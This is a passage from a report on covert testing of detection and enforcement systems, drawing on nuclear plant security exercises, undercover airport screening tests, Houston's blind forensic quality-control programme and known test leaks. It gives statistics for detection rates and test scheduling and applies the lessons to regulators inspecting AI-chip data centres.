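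When GAO looked again in 2006, the NRC had cut the notice to between eight and 12 weeks, but guards could still pick up other clues. Attacks tended to begin soon after the agreed starting time, and on one safety walk an employee's gestures may have shown the guards what the attackers were after. Inexperienced safety staff could also spoil a test. One plant used volunteers without a security background as controllers. Partly because they lacked training, and partly because the laser equipment had problems, the NRC couldn't reach a firm conclusion and had to inspect the plant again.

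Announced tests also have to give way to real emergencies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC suspended the exercises until February 2003. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, the exercises would have distracted guards who were already on the highest alert, and neither the plants nor the agency had enough people to run them. The suspension was sensible, but it meant nobody outside the plants tested the guards this way when the country was most worried about an attack.

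The NRC is now giving up much of its control over force-on-force exercises. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commissioners' decision to give plants a larger part in writing the scenarios. After the current cycle ends in 2028, the agency will only observe a single exercise that the plant runs itself. The nuclear industry had asked for an end to NRC-led exercises, and the commissioners were also responding to a presidential order to reduce regulatory burdens. The staff's proposals would cut force-on-force inspection from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*.

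The staff paper that gave the background to these changes also contains the best argument for caution. It lists three protections against conflicts of interest: a separate attack force, government-supplied laser equipment and scenarios that the NRC writes. None of them applies to exercises that plants run themselves. The industry manages even the separate attack forces, though under NRC oversight. The paper also reports that, at plants that have been through several rounds, exercises still expose weaknesses that inspectors could not find in the security plans.

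An observer can see whether the guards won but will find it harder to judge whether the plant chose an attack it knew it could defeat. The commissioners told the staff to step in promptly if performance declines, but if the exercises become easier, a real decline may not show up in the results.

### Three tests that went wrong

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, and at other US command posts, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training scenario had got into the computers that handled real warnings. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked with the radar and satellite stations that would have detected real missiles. They had detected nothing, and the alert ended. The military later built a separate centre where it could test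 software away from the live warning system.

Keeping test data apart from live data is an easy safeguard in training, but a covert test of a whole detection chain has to put something false into the live system, or the staff would have nothing to detect. The controllers then need another way to tell the two apart. They can give each false record an identifier that looks ordinary to the staff but appears on a private list, and they can leave at least one independent source of information untouched. In 1979 officers used the raw sensor data to establish that there was no attack, which would have been much harder if the test scenario had reached those feeds as well.

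On 2 January 2010, Slovak police tested the security checks at Poprad airport by hiding plastic explosive in the luggage of a passenger who knew nothing about it. An officer failed to remove it after the check, and the man flew home to Dublin with about 90 grams in his bag. Three days later, Irish police searched his flat, cleared nearby buildings and arrested him. They released him without charge after learning that the explosive had been planted for a test.

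Somebody should have been responsible for each item from when it left the store until it was returned, and the aircraft should have stayed on the ground until the count was complete. The police could also have avoided most of the danger by putting the explosive in a bag belonging to one of their own officers. The American investigators described earlier, who posted military equipment abroad, were more careful. They used non-working copies and told the foreign police beforehand.

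The third failure was a dispute about who could give permission. In September 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired a security company, Coalfire, to test several buildings. Two of its employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse at night and set off the alarm. They showed sheriff's deputies a letter of authorisation, and the deputies were satisfied after telephoning state officials. But when the sheriff arrived, he said the courthouse belonged to the county and the state had no right to authorise a break-in, and he had the two men arrested.

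They spent the night in jail on burglary charges, which prosecutors reduced to trespass and then dropped in January 2020. The men sued. In January 2026, shortly before trial, the county agreed to pay them $600,000 to settle the case, so no jury decided whether the arrest was lawful.

Testers need written authority that a police officer can check on the spot. These two had it, but it wasn't enough, because the letter came from the building's tenant and nobody had obtained the county's agreement. The equivalent mistake at a data centre would be to get permission from the company that rents the chips and forget the company that owns the building, or the police who would answer its alarm.

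### A procedure for a covert test

The rules for banks and the three failures suggest a four-step procedure. The details will vary, but a covert test that skips any step can hurt somebody or start a crisis.

1. Authorise the test in writing. The document should name the testers, the place, the dates, and the methods they may and may not use. Every body with legal power over the site should agree to it, through one senior person who can keep a secret. It should also name an official who will answer the telephone at any hour. Police should look up that official's number themselves, because a burglar could carry a forged letter with an accomplice's number on it. The person who authorises the test should postpone it if the defenders are dealing with a real emergency.

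2. Keep a log that the defenders can't see. Before the test starts, the controllers write down every object or false record they will plant, with its identifier, its location and the name of the person responsible for it. Somebody outside the test team holds a copy. When an alarm comes in, the controllers compare it with the log. If it matches no entry, they treat it as real and let the response run. Otherwise a real intruder who happened to strike during the test could benefit from the controllers' efforts to calm everybody down.

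3. Agree on a stop signal. Any controller or tester should be able to stop the test with a code word, without asking the others. The controllers also decide in advance how far the response may go. They might let an analyst open an investigation, for example, but step in before anyone shuts down a customer's machines or calls armed police. The covert test will then not cover the last links of the detection chain, and the regulator has to check those in a declared exercise.

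4. Clean up and account for everything. The testers remove what they planted and restore what they changed, and a second person checks both against the log. If something is missing, the controllers immediately warn everyone who might come across it, including authorities abroad. They also mark the planted violation as a test in every official record that mentions it. If they forget, the entry could later count against an honest operator or, between states, lead to a false accusation.

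## Keeping the test hidden from those being tested

Staff can find out about a covert test because the planted violation looks different from real work, or because somebody who knows about the test tells them. Either way, they do better than they would on an ordinary day, and the testers may never learn why. Laboratories have done the most to make test material look real. The best-documented leaks about tests come from American airports and a nuclear weapons plant.

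### How much better people do when they know

Laboratories usually call covert tests "blind" and declared tests "open". In 1981 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, compared the two at 13 laboratories that tested urine for 262 methadone clinics. These clinics prescribe methadone to people addicted to heroin and need to know whether patients are taking it and staying off heroin. The CDC chemist Joe Boone and his colleagues sent the laboratories hundreds of samples with known contents, some open and some blind.

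When the laboratories knew which samples were tests, their accuracy averaged 98%, and the worst scored 76%. On covert samples the average was 69% and the worst score was 11%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soaring Demand Erodes Drug-Test Labs' Efficiency* (1986). The researchers, who published the study in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1985, judged only six of the 13 laboratories acceptable at detecting methadone. For cocaine, morphine and several other drugs, only one or two were acceptable.

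The same laboratories took both kinds of test, so differences in laboratory quality don't explain the gap, though any difference in difficulty between the two sets of samples would contribute to it. There are also ordinary reasons to expect a gap. A toxicologist at California's health department told the newspaper that a laboratory with a star chemist will give them the test sample. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, an article on veterinary laboratories, adds that some laboratories analyse a test sample several times and report the average, but analyse a customer's sample only once. Others reportedly stop their normal work and recalibrate their instruments first. A laboratory can do these things without thinking of them as cheating, but only if it knows which sample is the test.

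Peter Bensinger, a former head of the Drug Enforcement Administration who by then co-owned a drug-testing consultancy, objected that the study no longer described the industry because laboratories had become better at confirming positive results and keeping samples from getting mixed up. Boone agreed that they had improved. He said he would be surprised if the gap had closed, but admitted that he had no current data. The 29-point difference therefore applies to one group of laboratories in 1981, though other evidence supports its direction. A national study in 1977 had also found more misses and more false alarms on covert samples, and Boone, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts*, concluded from three years of CDC surveys that a laboratory could do well on mailed tests and still do badly on patients' specimens.

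Covert samples were nevertheless rare. Of 35 companies the newspaper contacted, only two were sending them to the laboratories that tested their employees, although most experts recommended it. To prepare a sample, a company had to obtain illegal drugs lawfully, find clean urine, and verify exactly what the mixture contained. Federal rules later required some employers to make a certain share of their samples covert.

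### Houston's invented cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory independent of the police that analyses evidence mainly for the Houston Police Department, has gone much further. In September 2015 it began planting invented cases among the real ones. Such a programme can be public, as this one was, as long as the identity of the test cases stays hidden. That December the Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) announced that analysts in three of its nine disciplines no longer knew whether a given case was real.

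*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory's quality division makes up a test case. The division reports directly to senior management and is separate from the sections that analyse evidence. A staff member generates a case number in the police records system, uses a website to invent a suspect's name and date of birth, and picks a Houston street address from an online map. A drink-driving case also needs a made-up Texas driving licence number.

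The division then prepares the evidence. For drink-driving cases, it buys tubes of blood with a certified alcohol concentration, removes the supplier's labels and seals the tubes in the kit that police officers use. Drug samples often come from seized drugs that the police were about to destroy. To make fingerprints, a volunteer gets some skin oil on their fingers and handles a clean crowbar or drinks can. Staff sometimes spend a while sending messages and searching the internet on a new mobile phone so that an analyst will find something on it.

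The division then enters the case in the police evidence system and takes the package to the police property room, where it gets an ordinary barcode. From there it follows the same route as real evidence. Most requests for analysis must come from a police officer whose name the analyst can see, so several officers let the division send requests in their names. The division tells the officer about each request so that an analyst who calls with a question won't find that the officer doesn't know about the case.

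Invented suspects also have to stay out of real investigations. Volunteers' fingerprints are filed under false names in the local police database but under their real names in the state and federal ones. The division therefore invents only burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes, because the laboratory's procedures call for searching only the local database in those cases. A list of test DNA profiles keeps them out of the national DNA database.

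By 2018 the laboratory aimed to plant cases equal to 5% of each section's monthly output, or about 30 drug cases but only one firearms case. Materials cost about $30,000 that year, nearly all of it for blood tubes, compared with about $28,000 for the declared tests the laboratory needed for accreditation. Labour is a larger burden, since Hundl and colleagues think a programme like this needs at least two full-time employees.

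### What gave the cases away

Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the division submitted 973 samples and analysts finished 901 of them. Forty of the 901 were second opinions on firearms evidence, which were not covert because the examiner knew about the exercise but couldn't see the first examiner's conclusions. Analysts recognised 51 of the other 861 as tests, or about 6%.

| Type of work | Covert cases completed | Recognised as tests | Share recognised |
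|---|---|---|---|
| Blood and urine | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| Comparing fingerprints | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Phones, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the clues that pointed to a test were small. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer's. Several blood kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together and ended up in the same batch. Two analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same drug sample and noticed that their readings were almost identical. One firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and another thought the fired evidence looked too clean. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold it. In another case, the custody record showed that the quality division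 had handled the evidence.

The division's staff began writing messily or with the wrong hand, and they studied how the property room packed things. Drug supervisors stopped giving test cases to analysts who sat next to each other. Using drugs from real seizures also helped, because pure drugs from a supplier didn't look like what dealers sold in Houston. A tester planting a forbidden job on AI chips would have to look for similar clues that could reveal the test, such as a customer account with no history or an invoice that nobody pays.

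The division learned about these clues by rewarding analysts for spotting tests. An analyst who correctly identifies a test case gets a Starbucks gift card, and one who mistakes a real case for a test pays a dollar. Analysts also have to explain why they suspected a test. A drawback is that the reward made analysts unusually alert to possible tests, but without it they might have kept quiet and the division would have gone on making the same mistakes.

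People sometimes spot a test by luck. One examiner suspected that a gun was a test because it "smelled familiar" when she fired it. She was right, but she had never examined that gun before.

### What a perfect score can hide

All 901 completed cases counted as satisfactory. Where an analyst's answer differed from the expected one, the laboratory attributed the difference to how the division had prepared the sample. In one case, an analyst reported methamphetamine in what should have been pure cocaine, and the division found that it had contaminated the sample. In another, a cigarette dipped in the drug PCP, which the division had submitted once before, no longer contained enough PCP to detect. Testers need to know the right answer to grade a result, so they should have planted material checked before they submit it. If they look for preparation errors only after a surprising result, they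 may be too quick to excuse the analyst.

The definition of "satisfactory" was also narrow. A drug case passed if the analyst named the right substance. In one case that passed, the police had also ticked a box asking for a fingerprint examination, but the supervisor and the analyst both missed it, and the drug analysis made it impossible to search for prints. The laboratory added another check afterwards.

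Covert tests of blood-alcohol analysis can measure the size of an error, because each result is a number. Moral, Hundl and colleagues (2019) report the results of 317 covert cases up to July 2018 in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*. Analysts found no alcohol in any of the 89 alcohol-free samples. The other 228 contained alcohol at one of five concentrations. On average, the reported values were between 0.4% and 6.3% too low, within the laboratory's stated uncertainty of about 9%. The largest error was at 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the legal limit for driving in Texas. Reported values for those samples ran from 0.073 to 0.078, so a driver exactly at the limit would have tested below it every time. A laboratory that recorded only whether each test passed would not have noticed this error, which favours the driver.

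### How to score "inconclusive"

Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases under a microscope to judge whether the same gun fired them. Examiners who can't tell from the marks may answer "inconclusive", which is hard to grade as a pass or a fail.

Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 covert cases between December 2015 and June 2021. In 570 determinations, examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match. But they answered "inconclusive" in 225 comparisons that had a definite true answer. The article gives this as 40.3%, based on all 558 determinations where the testers knew the truth. Excluding the 29 of these on items unfit for comparison, the figure is 42.5%.

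| True answer | Comparisons | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 (69%) | 119 (31%) | 0 |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 (26%) | 106 (74%) | 0 |

The examiners were right in all 304 of their conclusive answers, or 57% of the time if inconclusive answers count as errors.

Neuman and colleagues argue that an inconclusive answer is not an error. A damaged bullet may carry too little information, and an examiner forced to choose would make real mistakes. They compare this to a chemical test that cannot detect a drug below a certain amount. The laboratory also deliberately chose difficult material, including bullets from Glock pistols, whose barrels leave poor marks. Consistent with the argument that poor evidence led to the inconclusive answers, examiners gave them on 62% of bullet items but only 22% of cartridge cases, which pick up marks from more parts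 of the gun.

The testers did not consistently record in advance which items they thought were too poor to judge, so nobody can tell a justified "inconclusive" from an overcautious one. An expert outside the section could examine each item before the testers submit it and record whether it supports a conclusion. In 12 more bullet comparisons, the testers no longer knew the right answer because they had forgotten to mark the bullets with invisible ink or the ink had rubbed off.

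Poor evidence may not fully explain the difference between 31% and 74%. Houston's examiners need stronger grounds to say that two items came from different guns than from the same one. In these tests, an inconclusive answer was about 2.4 times as likely when the guns were different (74 ÷ 31). A juror who took "inconclusive" to mean that the evidence pointed neither way would overlook evidence in the defendant's favour. The ratio may not hold for ordinary cases, since the test comparisons were unusually hard and some items appear in several of them.

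In enforcement, it makes sense to score an inconclusive answer by what happens next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts see 100 planted violations, report 55, dismiss five as harmless and mark 40 "can't tell". If "can't tell" closes the file, the detection rate is 55%. If it always leads to an inspection that would find the violation, the rate is 95%. Leaving out the 40 gives 92%, which isn't the detection rate in either case. If "can't tell" leads to an inspection, the regulator also has to count how often honest activity gets that answer, because each one adds an inspection. If it closes the file, a cheat can escape by obscuring the evidence enough to leave analysts unsure, even if the violation doesn't look innocent.

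Houston's experience also shows the value of hiding one examiner's opinion from the next. In eight of the 40 second opinions mentioned earlier, the two examiners disagreed at first but agreed after discussing the case. In the covert cases, where the second examiner could see the first one's conclusions, the laboratory documented only one such disagreement after it introduced a formal policy in 2018. The two sets of cases differed and the numbers are small, but some second examiners may have gone along with the first.

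### Warnings at American airports

Houston's police officers could keep the tests secret because they had nothing to gain from a good score, but at San Francisco International Airport, the people who knew about the tests were partly responsible for the performance being measured.

A private company, Covenant Aviation Security, screens passengers at San Francisco International Airport. It is supervised by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the airport security agency within the federal Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) reports that, between August 2003 and May 2004, TSA and Covenant staff in the control centre followed undercover testers through the airport on surveillance cameras and on foot. They told checkpoint supervisors where the testers were and what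 they looked like.

The practice grew out of two incidents in February 2003. On 6 February, a security breach emptied the airport's largest terminal, delaying or otherwise affecting more than 40 flights at an estimated cost of $800,000. Less than three weeks later, a television news crew ran an unauthorised test of the checkpoints. TSA's deputy director at the airport then arranged for the control centre to tell checkpoint supervisors whenever a test began. Managers said they wanted the centre to be able to react at once if somebody got through. Describing the testers to the supervisors did nothing to serve that reasonable aim.

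TSA's managers denied ordering anyone to pass on descriptions of the testers, but Covenant's staff gave the inspectors evidence that one of those managers had given the order verbally. The practice stopped in May 2004, when a Covenant employee in the control centre refused to take part and urged the company to intervene. Until January 2005, supervisors still heard that a test had begun, but not what the testers looked like. Since then, the control centre has known about tests but is not allowed to tell the checkpoints.

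Besides San Francisco, the airport in Jackson, Mississippi, came under suspicion. AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing* reports that the inspector general also found that screeners there had received advance word of undercover tests. An internal TSA review cleared the agency's local director of leaking. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *TSA's Management of Aviation Security Activities at Jackson-Evers International* (2008) is heavily redacted but contains a chapter on "improper efforts" to influence the results of covert tests.

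A leak in April 2006 spread much further. The inspector general's testers were in Jacksonville, Florida, at the third of 14 airports on their tour, and security staff at several airports had already started to warn one another. One of these warnings reached a TSA communications office, which reworded it and emailed it to about 388 TSA employees. The email described how the testers altered the dates on boarding passes and mentioned a woman whose identity card showed someone of a different race. A senior official recalled the email after 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had read it. Four recipients worked at airports still to be tested.

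Nobody at TSA told the testers about the warning, though they had 11 airports left and could have changed their methods or their team. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) harshly criticizes this failure. TSA replied that airport police had circulated the warning first, and that the duty officer believed the people it described might be impostors who posed a real threat. The inspectors didn't accept this. If the threat had seemed real, one would expect someone to have alerted the FBI, the air marshals or at least TSA's own intelligence staff, but the inspectors found no sign that anyone had.

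TSA's explanation points to a real difficulty. Airports should warn one another about a couple with forged papers who are trying to put bombs on aircraft, but if the couple are testers, the warning spoils the test at the next airport. Staff who recognise the testers' method and pass it on have partly succeeded, and the testers should give them credit. A touring team can reduce the damage by changing its members and methods between airports, and by requiring anyone who learns of a leak to tell the test controllers.

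The inspector general decided to keep notifying airport police and TSA's local directors before each test. TSA's own covert testers also give notice just before they start, for their own safety. Notifying officials risks a leak, as in San Francisco, where the warnings began with a deputy director. Giving notice late, and only to a few named people, at least limits the number of suspects when a test leaks.

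### Guards who had seen the plan

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003, its guards fought off four mock attacks. A computer simulation had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four. The site manager thought the results were suspicious and started an inquiry.

*Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), by the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, reports that two guards at a department site watched simulations of all four attacks the day before a test. The guards knew the test was coming, but they weren't supposed to know the targets or their order. Both men denied that the simulations had influenced what they did or told others to do. The inspectors watched the simulations themselves and found that certain early events would reveal which attack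 was under way. They concluded that nobody should rely on the test results.

The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors at Oak Ridge. Several said managers had been leaking plans since the mid-1980s, including which building and even which wall the attackers would target. According to guards, colleagues had followed the mock attackers on their preparatory tours, parked trucks to use as cover, and replaced weaker guards with stronger ones. Some had disabled the laser equipment that records hits by putting the batteries in backwards or smearing mud or Vaseline on the sensors.

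The inspectors found these accounts "credible and compelling", but nobody had documents to support them. Two employees of the guard company, Wackenhut, denied passing on secrets. They said the company trained its guards for attacks on the site's most vulnerable buildings, which were also the most likely targets in a test, so an employee who didn't know this might mistake good preparation for a leak. That is plausible for some of the training, but it doesn't explain why two guards watched the actual scenarios on the eve of the test.

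Wackenhut helped plan the tests it took, and its performance affected its fee. It did adopt one useful safeguard after learning that extra guards had been kept on standby for tests. Organisers would record where every guard was at a given moment and start the exercise from those positions.

Nine years later Y-12 had another leak. After a serious break-in in July 2012, federal inspectors prepared a written test of the guards' knowledge. To check that the questions suited the site, they sent the test, with answers, to the site's main contractor as well as to federal officials, who often didn't know enough about how the guards worked. A manager at the contractor forwarded it to the guard company for comment. Within a day, an officer described it at a meeting as a revised set of "job knowledge questions", and it went from captains to lieutenants to guards. An inspector found a copy in a patrol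 car at about eleven o'clock on the night before the test.

The guard company's staff said they thought the document was a training aid. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) calls that testimony questionable, partly because the document was clearly marked as a test. One officer had also warned, in the email sent with the document, against leaving the questions lying around or letting a guard hold them during an audit.

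The leak began with the inspectors' legitimate need for local knowledge. A regulator of AI chips would have the same need when planning a test in somebody else's data centre. After the Y-12 incident, the inspectors started using email that recipients couldn't forward, and at least once they checked test material with the reviewer in person. They could also have avoided showing anyone the test by asking about the site's procedures in general terms and writing the questions afterwards.

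### Finding out whether a test leaked

The simplest way to check whether staff can recognize the tests is to ask them. After each round, before anyone hears the results, staff can write down which events they thought were tests and why. The controllers compare these answers with their secret log, counting wrong guesses as well as right ones. Suppose an office handled 1,000 cases, 50 of them planted, and its analysts named ten as tests. If they were guessing at random, they would have only about a 40% chance of getting even one right, so eight correct answers would mean that something is giving the tests away.

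Houston's gift cards work because the analysts have no strong reason to hide what they noticed. Screeners who have secretly received a description of the tester have such a reason and will write that they suspected nothing, so controllers need checks for organised leaks that don't depend on honest answers.

One way to check whether screeners recognize the testers is to change the testers without telling anyone and compare the results. Suppose screeners catch the usual team in 32 of 40 tests (80%) and a new team with unfamiliar faces in 20 of 40 (50%). A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. With only ten tests per team, eight catches against five would prove very little. The new team has to use the same objects, hiding places and script, or the gap may only mean that its members are better smugglers. Ideally, both teams go out in the same weeks, in random order.

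When people do the detecting, scores on covert tests should also usually be lower than scores on declared ones. If the two are nearly equal, the staff may be just as careful on ordinary days, or they may know about the covert tests. A fully automatic sensor might score the same on both, so the comparison is more useful for evaluating analysts and guards than machines.

Together, the two comparisons give a rough estimate of how many tests have leaked. Suppose screeners catch 95% of declared tests, and that they do equally well on any covert test they recognise. If the new team's 50% is the true rate for tests they don't recognise, then

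share of the usual team's tests that leaked = (80 − 50) ÷ (95 − 50) ≈ 67%.

The estimate is too low if some of the new team's tests also leaked. It is also rough, with only 40 tests on each side, but the controllers can use it to distinguish an occasional slip from a standing arrangement.

Timing can provide more direct evidence that staff knew about a test. At San Francisco, the cameras followed testers before they had done anything wrong, and the control centre could retrieve a recording within about two minutes. An auditor who compared the recordings with the test schedule would have seen operators tracking a few apparently ordinary passengers from one camera to the next. The equivalent at a data centre would be an analyst opening a machine's records shortly before a planted job began.

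The organisers can also write down the result they expect and investigate if the staff do much better, as the site manager did at Y-12 in 2003. A simulation can be wrong, so a surprising success justifies questions but not an accusation. Of the four leaks with a known history, only the one at Y-12 was discovered from the test results. An inspector happened to find the 2012 test in a patrol car. At a congressman's request, the inspector general began investigating the airport email a year and a half after TSA sent it. The San Francisco investigation began with a letter from a screener, who sued for wrongful dismissal three months later. Regulators who want to hear about leaks therefore need to let employees report them without going through their managers, and to protect those who do.

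## How many tests to run, and how often

A covert test that stays secret ends in either a catch or a miss. One miss may be enough to reveal that a detector has stopped working, but a regulator needs dozens of tests to support a claim that a detector catches at least 90% of violations. How often to test is a separate question, because a detector that passed every test last year may have broken since.

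### Proving a detection rate

Suppose testers stage 29 violations and the system catches them all. A system with a true detection rate of 90% would manage that only 4.7% of the time (0.90^29), and a worse system would manage it even less often. The regulator can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the detection rate is at least 90%. When the system catches every planted violation, the general formula is

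L = 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of tests, L is the lowest detection rate that the results support, and 0.05 is the risk of error the regulator accepts. Five catches out of five support a rate of only 55%, and ten out of ten support 74%. It takes 59 to support 95% and 299 to support 99%. As a rule of thumb, the miss rate is below 3 ÷ n.

Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009), in *Pass-Fail Testing*, rearrange the formula to find the smallest number of tests for equipment that searches for hidden contraband: n = log(0.05) ÷ log(L), rounded up. They warn that the number becomes impossibly large as L approaches 100%. Showing a rate of 99.9% would take 2,995 tests without a miss, and they advise anyone who needs that much certainty to find another way to verify it. Even 29 tests would take nearly two and a half years at Houston's laboratory, which aimed to plant one firearms case a month.

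If the system misses one of the 29, the regulator has to find the detection rate at which 28 or more catches would happen only 5% of the time. That means solving

L^29 + 29 × L^28 × (1 − L) = 0.05

The first term is the chance of catching all 29, and the second is the chance of missing exactly one, which could be any of the 29. The answer is 84.7%, so one miss lowers the supported rate from 90% to about 85%. One more catch hardly helps, since catching 29 out of 30 still supports only 85%. The table gives the number of tests needed to support a given rate when the system misses some of them.

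| Detection rate to show | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Testers have to choose a column before they start. If they plan 29 tests and extend the series to 46 only after a miss, a system with a 90% detection rate has two chances to pass and will pass 7.2% of the time instead of 5%.

Requiring a perfect score takes the fewest tests, but it fails many good systems. A system that catches 99% of violations has a 25% chance of missing at least one violation in 29 tests. If the regulator runs 61 tests and allows two misses, the same system fails only about 2% of the time.

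A regulator may also want an upper limit, for example to tell whether a system has really got worse. The standard method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact probabilities. If the system catches s violations out of n, the 95% interval runs from L to U, where

- L is the detection rate at which s or more catches would have a 2.5% chance
- U is the detection rate at which s or fewer catches would have a 2.5% chance.

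If the detection rate is p, the chance of exactly k catches in n tests is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tests end in a catch. Adding up these chances gives the two conditions. You can solve them in a spreadsheet with L = BETA.INV(0.025, s, n − s + 1) and U = BETA.INV(0.975, s + 1, n − s), except that L is 0 when the system catches nothing and U is 100% when it catches everything.

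*Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020) calculates the interval for 17 catches out of 20 as 62% to 97%. A common textbook shortcut can produce nonsense with so few tests. Lu shows that one version puts the upper limit at 100.5%, and if a system catches five out of five, the simplest version gives an interval from 100% to 100%. In the 2025 mock attacks on American nuclear sites, the defence was effective in 30 of 33 exercises, which gives an interval of 76% to 98%.

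The same test results can lead to keeping or rejecting a detector, depending on whether they must show that it is good or that it is bad. Lu works through a rule that rejects a detector only if 20 tests show convincingly that its detection rate is below 95%. A detector that catches 17 of 20 is kept under that rule, but one with a true rate of 80% will catch 17 or more 41% of the time. For enforcement, it is safer to require evidence that a detector is good.

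Testers can learn more from each test by recording a number instead of a pass or fail. Ten planted violations that barely set off the alarm are much less reassuring than ten that set it off easily, but a pass-fail record shows both as ten passes. Lu therefore recommends measurements such as the time to detection, which can give a more precise estimate from fewer tests if the statistical model fits the data.

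All these formulas assume that every test has the same chance of success and that the results are independent. The first assumption fails if an engineer replaced the sensor after the fifteenth test, and the second fails if one alert analyst handled all 29.

### How long a fault stays hidden

A sensor can fail the day after passing its 59th test, so the regulator needs to know how soon another test would expose the failure.

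Let T be the number of days between tests and c the test coverage, the chance that one planted violation exposes the fault. A fault that begins at a random moment will on average begin halfway between two tests, so the first test comes T/2 days later. On average, (1 − c)/c tests fail to expose the fault before one succeeds, and each of these adds T days. Therefore

mean time hidden = T/2 + T(1 − c)/c

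With a test every 30 days and full coverage, a fault stays hidden for 15 days on average. If coverage is 50%, the average is 15 + 30 = 45 days. Testing twice as often would cut the average to 22.5 days, but a test with full coverage would cut it to 15 days without any extra tests.

The formula treats each test as a fresh chance to expose the fault. In practice, a given type of breach may always expose some faults and never expose others. If it exposes half the possible faults, average coverage is 50%, but the mean of 45 days is wrong because tests find half the faults after 15 days on average and never find the rest.

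Engineers who look after safety equipment have the same problem. A shutdown valve in a chemical plant may stay open for years, and a fault that would prevent it from closing gives no sign until there is an emergency. They therefore close it on purpose from time to time, which they call a proof test. If the valve develops λ hidden faults a year and they test it every T years, it is out of action for a share of the time equal to roughly

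λT/2

If a valve develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average and is tested yearly, it is out of action about 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 5% of the time. Suppose the test can detect only 90% of faults, and the rest last until the valve is replaced after ten years. Detectable faults then put the valve out of action 4.5% of the time, and undetectable ones 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 ÷ 2 = 5% of the time. Weekly tests would nearly eliminate the 4.5% but leave the 5% unchanged. This is a reason to vary the type of planted violation before increasing the number of tests.

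Tests can also be too frequent, if each one distracts the staff or takes equipment out of service. Imagine a monitor that develops one hidden fault a year, with tests that always expose it. Each test occupies the staff for a tenth of a day, during which they would miss a real violation. The share of time when the monitor is useless is about λT/2 + τ/T, where λ is now 1/365 faults per day, T is in days and τ is the 0.1 days lost to each test. It is smallest when

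T = √(2τ/λ) = √(2 × 0.1 × 365) ≈ 8.5 days

The monitor would then be useless 2.3% of the time, compared with 4.4% if testers came every 30 days and 10% if they came every day.

An operator, unlike a valve, might know when the next test is due. If tests always fall on the first of the month, the operator can cheat on the second and stop before the end of the month. Random timing prevents this. The controllers could use a computer to make a random draw each morning, with a 1 in 30 chance of a test that day. When tests come at random, T days apart on average, a fault stays hidden for T/c days on average. This is always T/2 days longer than with a fixed schedule, because a fault is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one.

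| Test coverage | Mean days hidden, test every 30 days | Mean days hidden, random tests averaging one every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 30 |
| 70% | 28 | 43 |
| 50% | 45 | 60 |
| 10% | 285 | 300 |
| 0% | Never found | Never found |

In return for the extra 15 days, random testing leaves no period that a cheat can be sure is free of tests. The chance of at least one test in a period of w days is 1 − e^(−w/T), which is 21% for a week and 63% for a month. Under a fixed schedule, an operator who knew the dates could cut both chances to zero or nearly zero by cheating between tests.

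With purely random timing, about 5% of the gaps between tests will exceed 90 days. The controllers could instead pick one random day in each 30-day block, which lowers the mean detection time to 17.5 days when coverage is full. But an operator who notices a test then knows that no more are coming in that block, unless the controllers sometimes add a second one. It is probably best to combine fixed and random schedules, with cheap declared tests of the sensors every week to find ordinary breakdowns and covert tests at random times to catch people who adapt to a timetable.

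### Estimating how many real violations escaped

Planted violations can also help a regulator estimate how many real ones the system missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, putting them back and seeing what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose testers plant 20 violations in a year and the system finds 16 of them, along with eight real ones. If it finds real violations as easily as planted ones, it found 80% of both, so

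real violations = 8 × 20 ÷ 16 = 10

and the system missed two.

The estimate depends on planted violations being as hard to find as real ones. They will often be easier to find, because testers have safety limits and less to lose if the system catches them, and the estimate will then make enforcement look better than it is. If the system finds only 50% of real violations, the eight real violations it found came from about 16, and it missed about eight. If it finds only 20%, there were about 40, and it missed about 32. The planted results would be the same in both cases. If planted violations are harder to find than real ones, the estimate makes enforcement look worse than it is.

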